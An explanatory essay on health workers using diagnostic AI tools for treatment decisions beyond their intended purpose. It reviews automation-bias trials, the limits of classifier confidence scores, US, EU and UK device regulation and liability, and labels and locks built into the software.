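When no trial has tested a tool's treatment advice, the health worker has to judge whether to trust it. Makers offer many of these tools to people without specialist training because specialists are scarce, but judging the advice takes some of the knowledge that these users lack. Orson Xu of Columbia University, who led a large experiment on AI advice about skin disease, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who could gain the most from AI are often the most easily misled by it.

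*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, mostly in Australia and New Zealand: 17 dermatologists, six GPs with an interest in skin cancer and seven melanographers (skin-imaging technicians, often former nurses). Participants thought inexperienced clinicians could benefit from AI as an expert guide, but feared they would rely on it too much, fail to develop their own judgement and miss its mistakes, so perhaps only experienced clinicians should use it. Experienced clinicians, however, typically made their own decision first and used AI to confirm it.

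One dermatologist turned off a tool that detects changes in moles because it circled every small change, and someone still had to know which ones mattered. A GP called AI "a useful tool for an intelligent doctor who knows its limitations". These are opinions, mostly from specialists about less experienced colleagues, so they don't show how often those colleagues are misled.

### Wrong answers and untested questions

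A health worker can fail to notice that an answer is wrong, or that nobody has tested the tool on that kind of question. These problems can occur separately. If the nurse's app had misread her first photograph, it would have given a wrong answer to a question within its scope. Its list of leprosy drugs may have been right even though its developers had never tested it on questions about drugs.

The nurse would have to know about the drug and how it interacts with the man's heart medicine to see that a dose is wrong, but she would have to know what the developers tested to see that the question is out of scope. A dermatologist might know no more about the app than she does, but could often judge the dose directly. The nurse can't, so she has a greater need to know the app's scope.

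Almost all the experiments test whether people notice wrong answers. Researchers give participants a case within the tool's scope, include some bad advice, and measure how much worse the participants do. To test whether people notice out-of-scope questions, researchers would have to give health workers a tool with a stated diagnostic purpose, let them also ask about doses and follow-up, and record whether they trusted those answers less. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The existing experiments can't show how often users recognise that a question is out of scope, but they are still relevant because users who can't spot a wrong answer have few other ways to tell.

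### Why the tool gives little warning

Many image tools are closed-set classifiers, which can only choose among the conditions on their list. The model gives each listed disease a score for how well it fits the photograph. A standard formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages. With three diseases and scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, the first disease gets

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃), where e is about 2.718.

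Suppose the list consists of leprosy, ringworm and eczema, and the app gives a photograph scores of 2, 1 and 0 for them. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The app divides each by that total and shows leprosy at 67%, ringworm at 24% and eczema at 9%.

Suppose the patient has vitiligo, which isn't on the list. The percentages still have to add up to 100, so if the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the app will still show leprosy at 67%. That means only that leprosy fits better than ringworm and eczema. The app can't show "none of these" unless its makers have added that option.

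The formula also discards information about how well the diseases fit overall. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same 67%, 24% and 9%, because only the differences between the scores matter. A photograph that fits none of the three diseases can produce the same confidence as one that fits leprosy well. If the scores were nearly equal, the app would show about 33% for each disease, which might make the nurse suspicious, but a real case of leprosy that also looked like ringworm and eczema could give the same result.

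The displayed percentages assume that the patient's disease is on the list, which can change the treatment decision. If 30% of the clinic's patients with such patches have an unlisted disease, and the photograph doesn't help identify them, the chance of leprosy is 0.7 × 67%, or about 47%. If the threshold for treatment is 50%, a nurse relying on the displayed 67% would start treatment that the corrected figure doesn't justify. To correct the figure, she would have to know which diseases are missing from the list and how common they are in her area.

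An LLM isn't limited to a fixed list, so it can name vitiligo and also answer questions about doses. It generates text by predicting likely next words, and it learns to write fluently from all its training text, not just the part about the drug in question. An answer about a rare drug combination can therefore read as smoothly as one about a standard textbook dose. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, Xu warns that this fluency can hide uncertainty.

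*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a paper on how physicians view the reasoning of LLMs, describes an LLM that suggested a large volume of intravenous fluid for a patient with acute kidney injury after heart failure. Fluid often helps when the kidneys aren't getting enough blood, but a weak heart may be unable to pump the extra volume, which can then build up in the lungs. A health worker who knew about the kidneys but not the heart would probably find the advice sensible, and nothing in its wording would indicate the danger.

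### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers studied the problem in image diagnosis before LLMs became common. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) found that good AI support helped the least experienced clinicians most, while faulty support misled clinicians at every level, including experts. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube et al., 2021), physicians reviewed chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses worse under either label. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI advice, but physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not.

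In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists of all experience levels showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The least experienced were the most likely to follow the system when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases, with help from an AI model that was sometimes systematically biased. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that 457 clinicians took part and that biased advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased advice.

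A more recent trial, described in the protocol *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), offered LLM advice to physicians who should have been well prepared to question it. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors were subtle, but the researchers intended trained doctors to be able to spot them.

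*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores cover all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores in the other three cases by an average of about 28 points. Physicians did not have to read the recommendations, but about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

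The trial had no group without AI, so part of the 14-point gap could come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. A physician who noticed an error and ignored the recommendation would still have been at a disadvantage compared with a colleague who received the right answer.

A second trial with the same basic design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a warning helps. All 72 physicians, again trained in AI, could consult ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations for six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating averaged the ratings of three LLMs from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence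 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This suggests that physicians can catch more errors than they do unprompted, and that the text of the advice doesn't prompt them enough. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The cues also concerned whether an answer was right, so they might not warn a user that a question was out of scope.

If physicians could reliably keep good advice and reject bad advice, a physician with an LLM should do better than the LLM alone. *AI Consilium* describes two randomised trials in which physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial of patient care tasks did score higher with GPT-4 than with conventional resources, as did those in a 2026 trial of AI-assisted diagnosis by Everett and colleagues. The physicians may have caught few of the AI's errors, or they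 may have rejected enough good advice to cancel out the errors they caught. Health systems often rely on a person to review what AI produces, but AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

### How far experience protects

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested how 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians used an AI model for skin diagnosis with several kinds of explanation. Columbia DBMI reports the results from the final paper, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. With explanations written by an LLM, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Medical students were noticeably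 more likely than experienced physicians to defer to wrong advice.

If the 13% gain when the AI is right and the 21% loss when it is wrong are percentage points, lay people benefit on average only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time, since 0.62 × 13 and 0.38 × 21 are both about 8. A maker can check whether its tool exceeds that figure for diagnosis. If nobody has tested the tool on a question, nobody can know whether relying on it helps or harms the user.

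The physicians' results are the best evidence against the paradox. Primary care physicians aren't skin specialists, yet they resisted wrong advice about skin disease, so a user may not need specialist training to notice errors. The study doesn't show whether nurses and clinical officers would do as well. Xu's explanation is that experienced physicians compare the AI's reasoning with what they already know, while less experienced users treat the reasoning as part of the evidence. If so, the same physicians may be more likely to accept wrong advice about a drug they have never prescribed.

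The physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before making up their own minds. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) similarly reports that some physicians followed the AI's bad suggestions, particularly if they saw them early, though physicians rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one when the AI was wrong. Someone who asks a tool how to treat a patient often won't have a plan yet. The nurse asked which drugs to use because she didn't know, so she saw the app's answer before she had one of her own.

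Specialists can also miss errors in their own field. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, an LLM system that answers questions using guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, 20 of them with at least ten years' experience after residency, each answered 16 questions about diagnosis, treatment and other topics. They then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers, but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

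In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did.

CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting citation, compared with 66% of the others. Physicians therefore generally had good reason to be reassured by a citation, but this made them vulnerable when one appeared to support a wrong answer. Still, 48 cases are few, and the researchers did not assign citations at random. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, which could have made both the answers and their citations more convincing.

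Much less harm occurred in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial of pathologists using an AI model to diagnose lung disease. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 12 of those 120 (10%), the pathologist adopted the error and the case met the researchers' strict definition of harm, although pathologists may have got some of the other 108 wrong without the AI's help. The result is reassuring about specialists who use an accurate tool for its intended task, but it is weak evidence about a nurse who asks an app about doses, since she lacks a specialist's expertise and the app may be wrong much more often.

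### Relying on AI where one knows least

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, measured how much doctors rely on AI outside their usual work. Nine primary care physicians drafted management plans for 200 written cases, one physician per case. They could use their normal references but not AI. They could then revise each plan after seeing a recommendation from Google's Gemini model. An LLM graded both versions on how well they followed *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians.

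| Type of case | Number of cases | Plans left unchanged | Adherent before AI | Adherent after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 95 | 22.1% | 61% | 74% |
| Emergency or general hospital care | 52 | 13.5% | 52% | 73% |
| Specialist care | 53 | 7.5% | 30.2% | 60.4% |

In this study, the physicians benefited most from AI on specialist cases, where they knew least. They left fewer plans unchanged on these cases than on others, and after revision the grader rated 22 of the 53 specialist plans higher and only one lower.

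The researchers planted no errors, so the study does not show whether users would have noticed bad advice. It also did not test whether users could recognise a question outside the tool's competence. The difference between 22.1% and 7.5% is not clear evidence of weaker scrutiny, because the first plans for specialist cases were worse and needed more changes.

The physicians, however, revised many plans that the grader had already rated adherent. About 58 of the 95 primary care plans were adherent from the start, but the physicians left only 21 unchanged, so they must have revised at least 37 adherent plans. Many of the changes were probably harmless, since most revisions added things such as tests, counselling or referrals.

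Harmful changes were rare. Across all 200 cases, physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4% and dropped a necessary diagnostic test in 3.5%. In one case, the advice was to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a confirmatory test, and the physician rejected it. Thyroid problems are common in primary care, so the physician probably knew enough to recognise the mistake.

The improvement in adherence may overstate the benefit to patients. The grading penalised omissions more heavily than unnecessary tests, which favoured the long, thorough plans that LLMs tend to write. No group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. Almost all of the researchers worked for Google, and they used Gemini models to write the cases, give the advice and grade the plans.

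Relying on the AI makes sense as long as it does better than the user would alone. Suppose a physician would plan 30% of specialist cases correctly without help, and the AI is right in 85% of them. Accepting all of its advice would raise the physician's accuracy to 85%. On some other kind of question, the physician might again be right 30% of the time but the AI only 20%, and accepting everything would then make the physician's decisions worse. Physicians can often tell that they are unsure and need help, but they can't tell from being unsure whether the AI is right 85% or 20% of the time.

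Non-specialists sometimes check a tool's advice, as most Kenyan users of the WHO skin app said they did. But they could disagree with the app only because they had made their own assessment. A nurse who has seen hundreds of rashes may well question an unlikely diagnosis, yet have no opinion on whether a red, sore patch is a reason to stop leprosy drugs. She would then have no disagreement to raise with a colleague, even if the app's advice was wrong.

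## What do the rules say about use beyond the intended purpose?

Regulators in the US, the EU and the UK all start from the maker's statement of what a device is for. The MHRA's workshop report explains that in the UK this purpose informs the device's risk class, which determines what evidence the maker needs. A maker that wants to sell a diagnostic tool for choosing treatment therefore needs new evidence, and often a new assessment. This applies even if the maker mentions treatment only in advertisements, because promotional material counts as part of the stated purpose.

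These rules mainly bind manufacturers. When a clinician uses a diagnostic tool to choose a treatment, the manufacturer's claims about the tool don't change, and what the clinician may do depends on the country. American law mostly leaves the decision to the clinician. The EU's device law leaves the consequences to member states, and British guidance puts the risk on the user.

### Clearance and clinical freedom in the US

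Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, reports that 1,195 of 1,247 AI devices (96%) came this way. The new device must have the same intended use as the older one. If its technology differs, it must also be as safe as the older one and raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

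Kim notes that FDA reviewers can use clinical or scientific data in a 510(k) review when they think it necessary, so he goes a little too far in describing 510(k) as having no testing requirements. Still, a tool can be cleared on little evidence, even for its stated task. Kim cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 AI systems for radiology did worse on outside data than on their developers' own.

A manufacturer needs a new FDA submission to make a major change to a cleared device's intended use, but a clinician doesn't need permission to go beyond that use. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act doesn't limit a health professional's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition in their own patients. A doctor who takes the absence of a triage flag as proof that there is no stroke is ignoring the FDA's letter on the subject, but probably not breaking its rules. The main legal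 check on that doctor is the risk of a malpractice claim.

### Decision support that is not a device

Since a change in the law in 2016, some decision support software has not counted as a device at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
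2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results in the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals, rather than to patients or carers, and does not replace their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

None of these conditions depends on whether the software is for diagnosis or treatment. An app that turns a photograph of a rash into a ranked list of diagnoses is a device because it analyses an image. Software that reads a glaucoma diagnosis in a patient's record and ranks the treatments is not a device if it also meets the fourth condition. So when a maker adds treatment advice to a diagnostic app, the FDA may regulate the original function but not the new one.

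The second condition provides a partial safeguard. The FDA generally accepts another device's result as medical information if the software uses the result in line with that device's labelling. Software that treated a stroke triage flag as a diagnosis and then listed treatments would presumably fail this condition. It would also fail because stroke treatment is urgent, and the FDA doesn't think clinicians can review a recommendation properly when they have to act at once.

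The FDA loosened its approach on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. It now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples show that a small change can bring a product back under regulation.

| What the software gives a health professional | Version the FDA will leave alone | Version it will regulate |
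|---|---|---|
| A specific antibiotic | Uses symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| A treatment plan for cognitive impairment | Uses the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences | Also analyses PET scans |
| A care pathway for back pain | Covers chronic pain | Covers acute pain from an injury |
| A prediction of cardiovascular events | Predicts longer-term risk | Predicts the next 24 hours |

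The revision followed years of complaints. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, write that it was unusual for the agency to make changes this large without asking for public comment.

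The next day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. The corrected text of 29 January still lists a document with that name among the agency's existing policies.

The fourth condition matters most for users without specialist training. The FDA's definition of a health professional includes nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as doctors. The FDA recommends that, to meet the condition, makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software. In its examples, the FDA also assumes that users have enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice.

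But being able to review advice is different from noticing that it is wrong, as the Pakistani trial with AI-trained physicians showed.

### Changes the FDA can approve in advance

AI developers often retrain their models, and a new submission for every significant change would be slow. A maker can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely effects. If the maker follows the plan, it doesn't need to submit each of those changes separately.

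For example, the maker of a skin app might plan to retrain it on photographs from newer phones, and commit to releasing the new version only if sensitivity stays above 85%. The maker couldn't use a plan to add advice on doses, because a device cleared through 510(k) must have the same intended use as the older device to which the FDA compared it. An app that also recommended doses would have a different intended use, so the comparison that justified the clearance wouldn't cover it. The FDA notes in its 2024 version of the same guidance that makers must generally make a new submission when a change affects the intended use.

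### The EU's device law and AI Act

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that provides information used for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions. Such software is in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it. It is in class IIb if the decisions could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Since the rule treats diagnosis and therapy alike, a diagnostic tool that gains a treatment function may stay in the same class, but its maker still needs evidence for the new purpose.

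The MDR mentions off-label use without defining it. Team-NB's *Data generated from 'Off-Label' Use of a device* (2022), a position paper from the association of notified bodies, explains that manufacturers must not suggest uses outside the purpose for which the device was assessed. They must also control the risks of foreseeable misuse and, once the device is on sale, look for systematic off-label use, which Team-NB takes to mean repeated or continuous use.

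Team-NB's examples of off-label use include using a device at a different stage of a disease. The nurse's second photograph could be off-label use in this sense if the app's stated purpose covered only patients who had not yet started treatment.

A maker that discovers a useful off-label use can try to add it to the intended purpose, but its existing records will rarely be enough. A log might contain thousands of doses that clinicians chose with an app's help, but nobody would know how those patients fared unless someone had followed them up consistently. The maker would usually have to run a clinical investigation, under the same requirements as for a device not yet on sale.

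LLMs make it harder to foresee misuse. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) imagine an LLM tool that helps GPs decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. The tool is intended for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, not for emergencies or for replacing clinicians' decisions on follow-up. One GP asks it to check an X-ray for lung cancer, and another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The tool answers both, but Onitiu and colleagues argue that the second prompt introduces a new intended use.

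Strictly speaking, the intended purpose is still whatever the maker stated, so "off-label use" better describes what the second GP did. But under the MDR, makers are expected to anticipate misuse, and this is hard when users can type any question into a text box. The GP could next ask which antibiotic to give for the abscess. Onitiu and colleagues propose that makers start from the likely users and uses and work backwards to the purpose and its risks.

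The EU's AI Act also requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use an AI system in their work, to follow the instructions for high-risk systems. AI devices that need a notified body's assessment generally count as high-risk. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that isn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. A hospital that set up a general-purpose LLM to recommend treatments could take on these duties. It is less clear whether a doctor who asks ChatGPT about one dose has changed the system's purpose.

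The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

Even clear rules have little effect if nobody enforces them. In *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) list 16 LLM-based health applications that they found by searching app stores and the web in November 2024. They found no medical device approval in the EU or the US for any of the 16. One was a blood-pressure tracker with an estimated five million or more downloads that had been among the 50 most popular free health apps in the EU's five largest countries. It contained a chatbot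 called AI Doctor that suggested diagnoses and treatment plans.

When a tester described chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. It didn't mention a blood clot in the lungs, which can kill. The app is for the public rather than clinicians, but it is a clear example of a modest tool that also gives treatment advice. Freyer and colleagues conclude that the app is a medical device because it claims a medical purpose, despite a disclaimer that it is no substitute for professional advice.

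### British guidance on off-label use

MHRA's *Off-label use of a medical device*, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales, tells users to follow the manufacturer's instructions. Anyone who departs from them without the manufacturer's approval does so at their own risk, and they or their employer could face claims for damages if something goes wrong.

The guidance allows for rare cases in which no device exists for what a patient needs. Clinicians who then use a device off-label should document a risk assessment, take precautions and review the assessment from time to time. They must also tell the patient during the consent procedure and note the off-label use in the patient's record.

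These steps suit rare, deliberate decisions, such as putting a cannula made for veins into an artery, and most of the guidance's examples are of this kind. A GP who checks a dose with a diagnostic app between appointments may not realise this is off-label use, and so won't assess the risk or tell anyone. If clinicians recorded every off-label use, researchers would have the count they currently lack.

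One example closer to AI is a laboratory running a diagnostic test on a type of sample that the maker doesn't recommend. The MHRA says that laboratories shouldn't do this, but that if there is no alternative, they are responsible for the result and should have strong data to support it. By the same reasoning, a hospital that wanted to use a diagnostic app to guide treatment would itself have to test the app's treatment advice.

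### Where the line is hard to draw

Nobody can tell whether a use is off-label without knowing what the product is for. Participants at the MHRA's AI Airlock workshop found this difficult for LLM-based products. The MHRA published its account of the discussion in June 2026, but the account is not official MHRA policy.

TORTUS, the note-writing tool, is a self-declared class I device, the lowest class. If it wrote "patient reports chest pain on stairs", it would be documenting what the patient said, but adding "probable angina" would be helping with the diagnosis. Even a summary that recommends nothing can affect treatment, because if it leaves out an allergy, the next doctor may prescribe the wrong drug. Participants also worried that clinicians would stop checking the notes once the tool had proved accurate.

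Participants thought Numan's health coach would come close to being a medical device once it interpreted a person's own blood results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They couldn't say whether telling someone they are anaemic, rather than low in iron, counts as what British rules call "direct diagnosis". Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually a lifestyle tip, but participants felt it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

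Participants also thought that software gives medical advice when it says "You have this disease" but not when it says "You may have this disease", because the second wording leaves the decision to the user. This seems to conflict with the same document's definition of direct diagnosis, under which an indicative diagnosis may be enough if the user is a lay person. "You may have this disease" sounds like an indicative diagnosis. If hedged wording did keep a product outside the rules, makers could avoid regulation by adding "may" to every answer, and users might still act on the advice.

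Participants were stricter about disclaimers. They felt that regulators shouldn't rely only on a line such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice", but should look at what the product does and how risky it is. This would be a considerable change, since the current system starts from what the maker says about the product.

If a product isn't a medical device, its maker has no legal duty under the device rules to monitor it after release. A wellness app that gradually began giving treatment advice could therefore go unnoticed for some time. Participants suggested technical guardrails, closer monitoring and a published "Disqualification Statement", in which the maker explains why the product is not a device and how they keep it that way. The MHRA would not enforce these statements.

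### Who may be liable

When off-label use of a tool harms a patient, the clinician is the person most likely to be held responsible. US doctors have a legal duty to meet professional standards of care, and patients who think a doctor has failed to do so can sue for malpractice. Courts consider medical records, professional guidelines and expert testimony. A doctor who had followed an app's untested advice could cite a guideline that agreed with it, but if the guideline disagreed, the doctor would have to explain why the app seemed the better source.

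In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians about an imaginary AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians said they would avoid the tool's output because they were unsure about their own liability. Kim mentions that fear of liability may instead push doctors to trust AI over their own judgement. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how common the tool is. A doctor who uses a rare tool stands out if something goes wrong, but once most colleagues use it, a doctor may have to explain why they ignored its advice.

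Hospitals and clinics can be liable too. The British guidance names employers as well as users, and Mansi and colleagues note that American hospitals share responsibility for procedures that keep AI tools safe. A clinic that told its nurses to base treatment on a diagnostic app would presumably be in a weaker legal position than one whose nurses did so without its knowledge.

A maker's best defence is that its instructions excluded the use and that it did nothing to encourage it. In the EU, the MDR forbids makers from hinting at such a use in their marketing and requires them to address systematic off-label use when they find it. A maker that broke either rule would find this defence harder to sustain, but a patient would not automatically be entitled to compensation, which is largely a matter for national law.

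### Should the law restrict off-label use of AI?

Kim argues that off-label use is riskier with AI than with other devices. Doctors use one common type of catheter in many ways that the FDA never reviewed, but they can check whether its diameter and flow rate suit the vein. Drugs can't be judged by inspection. Researchers learned only from testing that Adderall, a drug for attention disorders, also reduces appetite, and one physician later prescribed it to about 800 children for weight loss. But drug trials establish safe doses, which gives doctors some protection when they prescribe off-label. In Kim's view, AI is as hard to judge by inspection as a drug, yet the FDA clears it much as it would a catheter.

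Kim's main example is the stroke product Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke. In his hypothetical scenario, doctors come to treat its notifications as a diagnosis because they are usually right, and this habit could become standard care before anyone has tested it. He suggests regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a new FDA centre for it. Davis, in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, wants binding federal rules, along with state and private regulation, because she doubts that nonbinding guidance is the right tool.

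Defenders of clinical freedom can point out that much good medicine is off-label. Kim himself calls off-label use common and often essential, for example in treating children, who often can't take part in trials for ethical or practical reasons. Team-NB accepts that off-label use can be ethical when no approved device meets a patient's need.

The nurse's patient has such a need, and a ban on asking the app about treatment might leave him with no treatment for some time. But the case for clinical freedom also depends on the clinician being able to judge whether the new use is sensible. Unlike a surgeon using a catheter, the nurse can't judge this, because she has never prescribed the dose.

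Team-NB's distinction between isolated and systematic use suggests a compromise in which the law leaves unusual cases to clinicians but requires a proper study once a use becomes routine. Someone would have to notice when that happens, and most clinicians would have no reason to report it. The compromise would also do little about general-purpose chatbots, because clinicians can't go beyond the intended medical purpose if the maker hasn't stated one.

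## Which limits can be built into the tool, and do they hold?

The law rarely stops a clinician from using a diagnostic tool to choose a treatment, but makers can try to prevent this in the software. They can warn users, block certain inputs or outputs, withhold uncertain answers, or instruct a model to decline some requests. Whether a limit can prevent scope creep depends on what triggers it. Some limits depend on what the user asks for, so they can distinguish a request for a diagnosis from a request for a dose. Others depend only on how confident the tool is or how unusual the photograph looks, so a question about doses may not trigger them.

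### Labels, disclaimers and warnings

The weakest limit is a statement of the tool's purpose in its documentation or on screen. If the nurse's app displayed "for diagnosis only" above the chat box, she could still ask for a dose and get one.

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about what users need to know. They mention the misuse of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have finished curative treatment. People used it to help choose the first treatment instead, and the resulting recommendations were inadequate.

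Both groups wanted the documentation to include clear warnings about when not to use a tool. The AI experts said developers often write these warnings too vaguely, partly because someone without clinical training can't easily tell which kinds of misuse are dangerous. They suggested writing the warnings with clinicians and looking for misuse while testing prototypes.

The clinicians doubted that warnings would work because they expected colleagues not to read disclaimers, or to forget them by the time they used the tool. Some of the experts proposed pop-ups that would appear when someone used the tool out of scope, but several participants thought people would ignore these too because clinicians already see so many alerts. Mingels and colleagues asked participants what they expected and did not measure how anyone responded to a warning.

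General-purpose chatbots already carry warnings of this kind. According to *Directional AI Advice* (2026), OpenAI instructs its models in published guidelines to give medical information rather than definitive advice, and to refer users to licensed professionals. OpenAI also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the guidelines' aims, and a disclaimer may achieve this even if it changes nobody's behaviour. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly uses general-purpose LLMs for health decisions, despite the models' disclaimers that they are not for this use.

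The ratings and traffic lights in the earlier trial of ChatGPT's advice suggest that on-screen cues can have some effect. But the traffic light changed from case to case, so it showed physicians which answers to check. A "For diagnosis only" label looks the same beside a good answer and a dangerous one, and users can soon stop noticing it.

### Locked inputs and blocked outputs

A lock prevents out-of-scope use instead of advising against it. An input lock rejects certain patients or data, for example by stopping the tool from running if the user enters an age below 18. An output lock restricts what the tool can return, for example to a list of diseases.

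The AI experts in the Dutch study thought locking the scope in the software would be safest. The clinicians disagreed with one another, and some said they could judge the scope themselves. One pointed out that some people in their sixties function like someone over 70 or 80, while some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests, so a clinician should decide whether a model applies to a given patient.

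This is a good argument against rigid limits on patients. If developers tested a model on people up to the age of 70, its accuracy is unlikely to drop sharply at 71, and a doctor may reasonably think that a fit 72-year-old resembles the people in the test. The argument is weaker against limits on tasks, because knowing the patient well doesn't make up for a lack of evidence about the doses the app recommends. All the clinicians in the study worked in specialist hospitals or institutes, so they may have been better able to judge a tool's scope than a nurse in a village clinic.

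Delegates at the MHRA's AI Airlock workshop gave examples of technical guardrails: restricting responses to predefined use cases, disabling diagnostic outputs in tools that are not for clinical use, and prompting users to seek professional advice when they enter something high-risk. The first would stop the nurse's app from answering questions about drugs, if diagnosis were its only predefined use. The second addresses the opposite problem, where a wellness or note-writing tool starts to diagnose, but a maker could disable treatment outputs in the same way. The third warns users but does not restrict what the tool can do.

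Image classifiers such as DETECTRA have an output lock by design, but LLMs don't, so their makers have to add something that recognises and blocks treatment advice.

The best evidence on restricting a tool's output comes from the Kenyan study of the WHO skin app, although the study was not designed to test this. The app's image models return only diagnoses, but health workers often looked these up on Google to find a treatment, so the limit did not keep the diagnoses from guiding treatment in the clinic.

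The Airlock delegates foresaw a similar problem. If a maker restricts a regulated tool too tightly, users may lose interest and turn to a general-purpose model with no such limits. They therefore recommended that unregulated LLMs stop giving medical advice, but the maker of a skin app can't make that happen. A lock could even leave the nurse worse off if she turned to a chatbot that gave worse advice than the app would have. But having to change tools might remind her that the app's accuracy doesn't apply to the chatbot's answer.

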